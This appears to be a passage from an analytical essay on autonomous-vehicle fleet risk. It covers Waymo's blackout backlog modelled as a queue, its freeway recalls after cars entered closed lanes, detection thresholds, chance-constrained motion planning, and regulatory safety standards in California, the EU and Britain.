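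The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer isn't meeting new signals. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $T$ the minutes between dark signals for a moving car, $q$ the share of signals at which it asks, and $\mu$ the number of requests staff can answer per minute. When $M$ cars are moving, they send $Mq/T$ requests a minute. The queue stops growing once this equals $\mu$, so the number of cars still moving is $\mu T/q$, and the number standing is

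$$W = N - \frac{\mu T}{q}.$$

Each car waits $W/\mu$ minutes. At 15%, staff can keep only 667 cars moving. The other 133 wait at junctions for nearly seven minutes each.

| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Cars standing at once | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no lasting queue | no lasting delay |
| 15% | 133 | 6.7 minutes |
| 20% | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 30% | 467 | 23 minutes |

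The system seems to work well just below this example's limit of 12.5%, so an engineer who watched it at 10% would have little reason to expect trouble at 15%. Small outages wouldn't reveal the problem either, because fewer cars would meet dark signals. Waymo says its checks were effective in smaller outages.

Growing the fleet has the same effect. If 600 cars sent requests at 15% of signals, staff would receive 18 requests a minute and keep up. With 1,600 cars and no more staff, 933 cars would be stopped, each waiting 47 minutes. Once the fleet exceeds 667 cars, each additional car adds one to the number stopped.

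The values of $T$, $q$ and $\mu$ on 20 December are not public. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said the company could add more to meet demand, but the backlog shows that it didn't do so fast enough that evening.

### Why the rule suits one car but not a fleet

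How long a car waits for a confirmation check depends on how many other cars are asking for one. For a single car, the check seems an obvious choice, because it takes a few seconds when an assistant is free and may prevent a crash at a confusing junction. A designer who treats the delay as fixed makes the same kind of mistake as a planner that forecasts traffic but ignores its own effect on it.

On an ordinary day, cars send requests for help for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks in one street and a badly parked van in another. Suppose each of the 800 cars sends one request every 80 minutes on average. Staff then receive about 100 requests every ten minutes. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, which is 10. Staff can answer 200 requests in that time, ten standard deviations above the average, so a serious backlog will practically never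 form.

During a blackout, the cars' requests are no longer independent. The same event prompts every car in the area to send one, so the requests no longer average out. The company would get no warning of this from years of ordinary days, which would show only how the system handles unrelated requests.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when work arrives in batches. In their model, software simulates several possible futures for a car in difficulty and sends them all to different assistants at once. One way they set the number of staff $c$ is to keep the chance that a new batch exceeds the centre's capacity below a chosen limit:

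$$P(Q + B > c) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is the number of tasks already in the centre and $B$ is the size of the new batch. They also let the batches and the staff grow in proportion. The load doesn't become smoother as the centre grows, as it would with independent requests, but keeps jumping whenever a batch arrives.

Daw and colleagues conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. Their staffing estimates use records such as companies' 2018 reports of when test cars needed a human to take over. Such records can be used to estimate how much help cars need in ordinary driving, but they are of little use for an evening when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason.

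Stops are also more dangerous when many happen at once. In a blackout, more cars stop, the queue keeps them there longer, and each minute they block the road matters more because emergency crews have more calls to answer. The fire department's calls were 58% above average that day.

A car waiting for confirmation may also be in a worse position than one that has made a fallback stop, because it hasn't looked for a safe place to stop. This hardly matters if the confirmation comes in ten seconds. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car should count as "level 4" if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Level 4 is the industry's term for a vehicle that handles its own fallback within set conditions.

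A time limit on waiting would make the cars less dependent on staff. In the example, if every car waited no more than one minute before turning off and parking, at most about 24 cars would stand at junctions at once, instead of 133. This works only if each car can turn off safely without help and find somewhere to park.

Losing contact with staff altogether would be worse. Smith suggests that a power cut could also disable wireless communications. In the example, if no answers came and cars kept waiting, about 670 of the 800 would be stuck within an hour. An earthquake could cause such a failure while every ambulance in the city was out on calls.

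### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there had this information and sent fewer requests. It later told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize problems. It declined to say how many people it had added.

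Marking the region lowers $q$, and adding staff raises $\mu$. In the example, either lowering $q$ from 15% to 10% or answering 24 requests a minute instead of 20 would prevent the queue. The alert saves time, which matters because the backlog builds quickly. In the example, half of the 133 cars would be stopped after 23 minutes. On 20 December, Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

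With fewer checks, cars also cross more junctions without an assistant's approval. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how often an assistant would have told a car not to go, which Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't report. If assistants almost always approved the crossing, the old rule was too conservative for a large outage, because it caused long stops and prevented few mistakes. Waymo's decision to have the cars cross "more decisively" suggests that the company found this.

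Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because each car apparently did what its designers intended. But the confirmation rule was part of the software, and Waymo changed both the software and its operations.

These changes address dark signals, but the next large jams had other causes, so an alert for dark signals would not have helped. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in the gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars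 got stuck at flooded streets in November and caused more jams.

### How regulators responded

Regulators struggled at first to find out what had happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The CPUC (2026) then ruled that companies must justify such claims in detail and submit unredacted answers under seal. On 30 January Waymo voluntarily published the main figures but maintained that its regular reports should stay confidential.

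The strongest new rules came from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It adopted them in April, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
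- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Remote staff must meet new standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised, as well as system failures and hard braking.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, or the weather in which it drives, when public safety requires it.

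The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53 minutes on hold. The two-minute rule is harder to rely on in a blackout, because a car waiting for an assistant or boxed in by other stalled cars may be unable to leave when the company tells it to. The power to limit fleet size could prevent the queue. In the example, a limit of 667 cars would have kept requests within the number staff could answer.

The rules faced an early test on the Fourth of July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect. In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Mayor Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie asked for statewide standards and proof that the systems can handle large-scale incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully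 supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

SFMTA asked the CPUC in February to make emergency planning an early priority. The commission's proposed decision in September, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), instead dealt with matters such as exemptions, airport service and reinstating suspended permits. It left the proceeding open, so the commission could still take up emergency plans later.

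### Judging the fleet as one system

Safety statistics usually describe how often something goes wrong per car or per mile. At the March hearing, Waymo said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure matters, but it doesn't show whether the cars are likely to fail at the same time.

Two fleets of 800 cars could have identical records for each car, with every car stuck for 1% of the year, and still affect a city very differently. In one fleet, the cars get stuck independently, so about eight are stuck at any moment and traffic flows around them. In the other, the cars get stuck only once a year, but all 800 are stuck together for three and a half days, which can paralyse the city.

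Stalled robotaxis can also trap one another. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout, and argues that staff may need to free particular cars first. A system that handles requests in order of arrival could direct staff to cars that are still blocked in. Treating each car separately also causes problems on the street. In comments to the DMV, the SFMTA objected that, when several vehicles have stopped, posting someone at each one to contact its remote staff would unreasonably burden first responders.

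Koopman and Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, think companies with fleets above a certain size should meet extra permit requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. SFMTA proposes that companies expand their emergency plans as their fleets and service areas grow, and test those plans in exercises with city agencies. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's proceeding needed to address, because its cars had handled most dark signals correctly and it had already made improvements.

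Waymo's argument is weaker because dark signals are only one of the things that can stop many cars at once. Tandon and colleagues record that ten robotaxis stopped together in the city's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023, before the blackout. The jams of July and November 2026 came after it. A requirement that covers any surge, whatever its cause, therefore seems better supported than a series of fixes, each designed for the most recent surge. A company could show, for instance, how many of its cars would block traffic lanes if requests rose tenfold or remote assistance failed, and how long it would take to clear them.

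A company can also take the whole fleet off the road before trouble starts. On 22 November 2026, four days after the flood jams and five days after regulators barred its cars from California freeways, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service starting the next day because of a forecast storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Parking the cars keeps them from blocking ambulances but also leaves passengers without a ride. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from major events may work in the short term but can't be a permanent answer, since a hospital technician still has to get to the emergency room. Such pauses will do more harm as more people come to depend on robotaxis.

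## What happened as robotaxis became more assertive

Months before the blackout, Waymo began making its cars more assertive, so that they accepted smaller gaps and claimed right of way sooner. This could shorten waits at junctions and give other people fewer chances to exploit the cars' caution. But in 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into places they should have stayed out of, and California barred them from its freeways.

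Engineers had wanted less cautious cars for a decade. Fortune (2015) reported that Google's driverless-car project, which later became Waymo, was already designing its prototypes to cut corners when turning, creep at stop signs and pause less often. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Waymo (2022) rejected fixed rules such as keeping 40 centimetres from every object, because cars in dense cities routinely have to fit through tight spaces.

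### What changed on the road

In June 2025, SFist (2025) summarised a San Francisco Chronicle reporter's rides with William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting how robotaxis behaved. The cars had started rolling forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Riggs saw them anticipating more and driving more assertively in general.

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives further accounts. A driver in San Francisco followed two Waymos that changed lanes at the same moment in a tunnel. A waiting car began to accelerate just after a pedestrian had passed in front of it. One passenger, who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown. She now takes them there, though some of the passes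 feel very close.

Bindley also described the change at four-way stops in an NPR interview, WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). When a Waymo arrived at the same time as another car, it used to always let the other car go first. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn.

Waymo confirmed that it had made the change on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company's cars needed to be "confidently assertive" for it to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

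David Margines, another product manager at Waymo, argued that assertive cars are safer because they do what other drivers expect. SFist had not seen the data behind this claim. Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't separate the miles driven before and after the change. The accounts from the street also don't measure how much smaller the accepted gaps became.

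Some of the reported behaviour may not have been assertiveness. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. The car may have failed to recognise the sign. Waymo told Bindley that it doesn't intentionally make its cars bend the rules.

Drivers and pedestrians can't easily tell whether a car has misread them or is refusing to give way. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, when the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler took one step into a crosswalk and stood still, Waymos often didn't stop. Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion. A car that does this is harder to exploit, but it may drive past someone who stopped only because the car was coming. Fowler objected that California law requires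 cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

### Tesla's rolling stops

The regulator NHTSA had already limited one kind of assertive driving. Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. NHTSA objected that failing to stop could raise the risk of a crash. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature.

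Many people drive this way themselves. One San Franciscan told Bindley that she makes rolling stops when it's safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. A friend had told her about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without stopping completely. Waymo says it designs its cars to make full stops.

A full stop at an empty junction wastes a few seconds, but it gives some protection to a cyclist whom the software hasn't detected. Rolling through relies on the software having detected everyone. Tesla's cars were behaving as designed, so the company could comply quickly just by switching the feature off.

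### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

Waymo's failures on freeways were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's description of the first of these. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. In May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" and wrote that the car had "sped away from the cops".

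Waymo changed its software or operations after each group of incidents, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe the later incidents from Waymo's November recall filing.

| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
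| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but three cars entered a closed lane three days after the 6 November update. Philip Koopman had criticised this pattern of failed fixes after the first construction-zone recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued that Waymo should have investigated thoroughly after the first incident on 11 April. He noted that earlier quick fixes for flooded roads and stopped school buses had also failed to prevent further incidents.

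Another November incident involved a traffic break, in which police slow a whole freeway so that crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on zigzags across all the lanes and nobody passes it. On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass the police and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

The California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson confirmed the traffic break had also contributed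 to the order. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

Waymo then paused all freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which it announced the next day. One covered the closed lanes. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the other covered junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. In the incident behind the second recall, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed.

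Waymo finished updating its cars for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand on 6 November. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, the company was still working on a fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Was the assertive style to blame?

Nobody has shown that the more assertive style caused these failures. The timing is a reason to suspect it, but Waymo's cars also began carrying passengers on freeways after 2024, so they would have encountered more closed freeway lanes however assertively they drove.

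The closest documented link concerns school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until they go off. Some Waymo cars stopped, or slowed to stop, and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what others would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

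Waymo's explanation for why these cars proceeded when they were required to stop involves a courtesy towards buses and a faulty prediction. It doesn't mention the assertive style, although an overly assertive car might be expected to make the same mistake. The features had existed before the August change without causing this problem. Waymo corrected the software in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after the fix.

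Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered construction zones because the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This doesn't suggest general boldness either. A car that drives between cones to avoid another hazard is too cautious about that hazard and not cautious enough about the construction zone. Making it more cautious about everything might worsen the problem.

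Assertiveness could still have contributed indirectly. A car that stops at anything odd will stop at a row of cones even if it can't interpret them. If engineers make it less hesitant without improving its recognition, it may start driving into scenes it could never interpret. Testing this would require replaying the same closures with older and newer versions of the software, and Waymo hasn't published such a comparison.

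### Moving the threshold or improving recognition

Within five months, the same fleet was too hesitant at dark traffic signals and not hesitant enough at cones. A single setting for "caution" can't correct both. Signal detection theory explains why, by separating how well a detector tells two things apart from how readily it raises an alarm.

Suppose the software gives every stretch of lane with cones nearby a score for how closed it looks. The scores of open lanes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of closed lanes follow the same curve around a higher average, $d$. The car stops before entering any lane that scores above a threshold $c$. Its two error rates are then

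$$\text{false stops} = 1-\Phi(c), \qquad \text{missed closures} = \Phi(c-d),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Raising $c$ reduces false stops but increases missed closures, and lowering it does the reverse. Increasing $d$, through better sensors, maps or training, moves the two curves apart, so both errors can fall. This is better discrimination.

The best threshold also depends on the place. Say one in 100 of these lanes really is closed, and missing a closure is $k$ times as bad as a false stop. The expected cost is lowest at

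$$c^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{99}{k}.$$

On a slow street, the car can often still stop once it gets closer, so let $k$ be 10. On a freeway, where workers may be standing in the lane, let $k$ be 1,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | False stops, as a share of open lanes | Missed closures, as a share of closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Both roads, one threshold ($d=2$, $c=1$) | 16% | 16% |
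| Slow street, its own threshold ($d=2$) | 1.6% | 56% |
| Freeway, its own threshold ($d=2$) | 56% | 1.6% |
| Slow street, better discrimination ($d=4$) | 0.5% | 8% |
| Freeway, better discrimination ($d=4$) | 8% | 0.5% |

With one threshold for both roads, the car stops too readily on the street and not readily enough on the freeway. Giving each road its own threshold cuts the expected loss by 59% on both. But on the freeway the car now stops for more than half of the open lanes that have cones nearby, and a needless stop in fast traffic is dangerous. Doubling $d$ reduces both needless stops and missed stops on both roads, and cuts the remaining loss by 82%.

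These equations don't include how readily a car claims a gap. At a four-way stop, the car has already detected the other driver and has to decide how long to wait before going. Engineers can shorten that wait and, in the same update, make the car stop more readily for cones, but they can't safely assume that success with one change means success with the other.

Waymo wants its cars to go round a stopped delivery truck but must prevent them from going round a patrol car that is zigzagging to run a traffic break. The manoeuvres are similar, so the car has to recognise which situation it is in. Making the cars less likely to overtake would have helped at the traffic break but left more of them stuck behind trucks.

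In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, on faster roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). Better detection alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the error was in the car's response. The June update for construction zones improved recognition, changed which hazards took priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Slowing is less disruptive than a full stop and gives the sensors more time, so engineers can set it to begin at a lower score than stopping. But the car also needs a rule for when to stop completely.

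Keeping every car off the freeway ensures that none enters a closed lane there, but it also prevents every freeway trip. Before lifting its ban, the DMV could ask how often Waymo's cars enter closed lanes and how often they stop needlessly in open ones. It would need both figures, because Waymo could improve either one just by changing how much evidence a car needs before it treats a lane as closed.

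## How much risk to accept

A car that moves among people can't reduce its risk of a collision to zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers do this when they set the planner's risk limits, and regulators do it when they decide which cars may carry passengers. A limit that is too strict makes the car freeze or wait too long. If it also ignores the harm that waiting causes, tightening it can make the road more dangerous.

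### Limits on probability

A chance constraint limits the probability of a harmful event, instead of ruling out every plan in which the event is possible. Suppose a plan has $N$ steps, and $C_t$ is a collision at step $t$. The planner can limit each step separately,

$$P(C_t) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t,$$

or limit the plan as a whole,

$$P(C_1 \text{ or } C_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } C_N) \le \Delta.$$

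A 1% limit on collision risk at each of 50 steps allows a total risk of up to 50%, because the chance of at least one collision can be as high as the sum of the chances at each step. If the steps are independent, the total is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. The total is 1% only if a single cause, such as a pedestrian who never looks up, would lead to a collision at every step or at none.

The simplest way to hold the whole plan to 1% is to give each step an equal share, which is 0.02%, but the planner then needs wider margins. Suppose a pedestrian is again walking down the middle of the 4-metre corridor, and the forecast of their sideways position has a standard deviation of half a metre when the robot passes. With a 1% limit, the robot must stay 2.33 standard deviations from the expected position, which leaves 0.84 metres of free space on each side. With a 0.02% limit, it must stay 3.54 standard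 deviations away, which leaves 0.23 metres. A robot half a metre wide can therefore get through with the 1% limit but freezes with the 0.02% limit.

Limiting the risk of each plan doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip, because the planner makes a new plan every fraction of a second. He and colleagues' persuasive planner required a 98% chance of keeping the cars 7.5 metres apart over the next five seconds. If a car had a 2% chance of failing to do so in every five-second stretch of a 20-minute trip, and the stretches were independent, it would almost certainly come within 7.5 metres of another car at least once. But most of a real trip carries hardly any risk, and the car can change its plan when somebody does something unexpected. The planner's risk limit is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will crash.

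### Spending the risk where it helps

Equal shares waste most of the permitted risk on steps that don't need it. Ono and Williams proposed risk allocation as a remedy, according to *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018). The planner chooses a separate limit $\delta_t$ for each step, subject to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \delta_t = \Delta.$$

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) illustrates this with a racing car that must reach its goal as fast as possible while keeping the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. The car should use its allowed risk where driving close to the wall makes the route much shorter, and stay farther away where driving close would save little time.

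Suppose the robot in the corridor is alongside the pedestrian for only five of the 50 steps. The planner can allow a risk of 0.19% in each of those five steps and divide the remaining 0.05% among the other 45.

| Limit | Limit at each passing step | Highest possible total | Free space on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | 1% | 50% | 0.84 m |
| 1% in total, equal shares | 0.02% | 1% | 0.23 m |
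| 1% in total, most of it for passing | 0.19% | 1% | 0.55 m |

The robot now gets through, with the same limit on the total as when it froze.

Other planners leave allowed risk unused in the same way. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) allowed a 3% chance of failure. Dividing this risk equally among the steps made the planner much more cautious than intended, with a true chance of failure far below 3%. An iterative method that repeatedly moves unused risk to the steps that need it brought the true chance very close to 3%.

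The iterative method has to start from a plan that already meets every limit, and a robot that has frozen with risk divided equally among the steps doesn't have one. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* therefore describes a variant that moves risk from steps with plenty to spare to steps that exceed their limits, which can make an unacceptable plan acceptable.

Some of the waste comes from how planners describe obstacles. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) first divides the permitted risk among every side of every obstacle at every step. With 50 steps and five square obstacles, dividing a total of 1% equally gives each side 0.001% per step. But a robot avoids a square by staying beyond any one of its sides, so the paper shows that the other three need no share. Dropping them quadruples the limit for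 the remaining side without any extra search.

The risk that equal shares leave unused protects the robot when its forecasts are wrong. Risk allocation gives up some of that protection, and its formulas don't account for the loss. Suppose the pedestrian's true standard deviation is 0.6 metres instead of the forecast 0.5. With most of the risk allocated to passing, the five passing steps would carry a total risk of up to 4%, four times the limit. In a corridor with enough room, the wider margins from equal shares would have kept that total below 1%. An engineer who allocates risk efficiently therefore needs better evidence that the forecasts are right.

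### The risk of waiting

All these formulas count only collisions on the robot's own path, so waiting appears to satisfy any limit.

Suppose a car has stopped partway into a junction and can either go now or wait 30 seconds. The made-up figures below give the chances of a serious injury per million such decisions.

| How the injury happens | Go now | Wait 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits someone on its own path | 1 | 0 |
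| Another vehicle runs into the standing car | 0 | 1.5 |
| A driver swerves round the car and hits someone | 0 | 1 |
| The car delays an ambulance and the patient suffers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 3 |

The total risk of waiting is three times that of going. A planner that counts only the first row still waits, because it compares a 1 in a million risk from going with zero risk from waiting.

A strict limit makes this worse. If the planner may accept a risk of no more than 0.5 in a million on its own path, it must wait. If the limit covers all the harm, neither option meets it, and the planner needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the smaller total.

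The table even flatters waiting, since the car will still have to cross afterwards. Waiting makes sense only if it leads to a safer crossing. Let $g_0$ be the risk of going now, $g_1$ the risk of going at the next good opportunity, $t$ the time until then, and $w$ the risk that waiting adds per second. The car should wait if

$$wt < g_0 - g_1.$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.1 in a million per second. If the next gap would cut the crossing risk from 1 in a million to 0.2 in a million, the car should wait up to eight seconds for it. On a quiet street where $w$ is a tenth as large, the car should wait up to 80 seconds. The same car should therefore wait longer in some places than in others, even if the gaps are identical.

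The weak point is $w$, because hardly anyone has measured it and a company that wants shorter trips has a reason to overestimate it. In the table, waiting would become the safer choice if its risk were less than a third of the assumed value, before allowing for the later crossing. An engineer who knows $w$ only to within a factor of ten therefore can't calculate which choice is safer. But leaving $w$ out assumes that it is zero, and the blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin show that it is not.

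### Four standards for the total

Regulators rarely judge single decisions. They compare a vehicle's total risk with a standard, and four standards recur:

- The vehicle must be safer than human drivers on average.
- It must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.
- Its makers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- The risk must not be unreasonable.

A hypothetical fleet of hesitant cars shows how they differ. The fleet's crashes seriously injure 50 people per billion miles, and its needless stops lead to another 15 serious injuries in incidents that don't involve its cars, such as crashes between drivers trying to get past. Counting both kinds of injury, average human drivers cause 100 over the same distance, and careful and competent drivers cause 60. A cheap software update would prevent 10 of the fleet's 65 serious injuries.

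| Standard | Counting only the cars' own crashes (50) | Counting all the harm (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver (100) | Passes | Passes |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver (60) | Passes | Fails |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails without the update | Fails without the update |
| No unreasonable risk, as EU rules define it | Passes | Fails |

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving popularised the first standard in 2017 as a "positive balance of risks". Later documents disagree about which human driving to compare against. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry definition that requires fewer crashes than an average human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle as the benchmark, which is presumably safer than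 an old car with a tired driver. Under either version, a company can offset the injuries its cars' hesitation causes against the drunk-driving crashes they avoid, so the standard gives it no reason to remove the hesitation.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* also explains how to estimate the total before a car goes on the road. For each kind of situation $s$ that the car is meant to handle, the assessor multiplies how often the situation arises, the chance of a crash, and how bad the crash would be:

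$$R = \sum_s \text{exposure}(s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s) \times \text{severity}(s).$$

A situation that isn't on the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, even if it's a car standing in a junction when a fire engine needs to get through. If somebody does list that situation, the formula still counts only crashes, so it leaves out any harm the delay does to a patient.

Being as safe as a careful and competent driver is harder than being as safe as the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Hesitant vehicles may also fare worse under this standard. A competent driver doesn't stop halfway through a turn without a reason, so an assessor who looks at behaviour could fail a car that does, even if its crash record is good.

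The third standard, ALARP, comes closest to testing whether a policy is too conservative. Under it, a car that is safer than any human driver still fails if its makers could cheaply make it safer. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) recommends ALARP to govern the repeated search for dangerous situations. It also warns that records of human driving may misrepresent how often automated vehicles meet such situations, because these vehicles drive differently. For example, a car that stops more often than people do will more often have someone approaching fast from behind.

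ALARP can also make a car too cautious. If the makers count only collisions on the car's own path, stopping more often is nearly always a practicable way to reduce them.

The fourth standard depends on what "unreasonable" means. European and UN rules compare the risk with that of a manually driven vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the driver in this comparison must be competent and careful, so under these rules the fourth standard amounts to the second. The industry definition discussed in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* instead calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable. The industry document containing that definition also calls a risk acceptable if, among other things, the company developing the car accepts it. *Redefining Safety* criticises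 this for giving developers too much influence.

Nolte and colleagues warn against reading any of these standards as a demand for zero risk. Developers can't foresee every situation on an open road, and if they respond by making the car extremely cautious, they sacrifice the mobility that people wanted from it. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating mobility as one of the values a vehicle can harm, so that a car that strands its passenger on an empty street has done some harm even though nobody was in danger. This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth avoiding one injury.

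### British and UN rules at the end of 2026

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the second is that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them. The second aim matters for hesitant vehicles because it covers everyone on the road, including other drivers who crash into each other while trying to get round a stalled car.

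In its consultation on a draft statement published in June 2026, the Department for Transport sets the standard for self-driving cars at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, not higher, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence had warned that a higher standard might lead people to drive more aggressively if the cars seemed too cautious.

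The department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few driverless cars to test whether they meet such a target, and collision figures would arrive only after the decision to allow the cars on the road. Assessors will instead look for behaviour typical of good drivers, and the department assumes that this will keep total collisions acceptably low. That assumption is doubtful for a fleet. Each of the Waymo cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout might have passed a test at a single dark traffic light. The Act requires a yearly assessment of how automated vehicles perform on the road, which could reveal such a problem afterwards.

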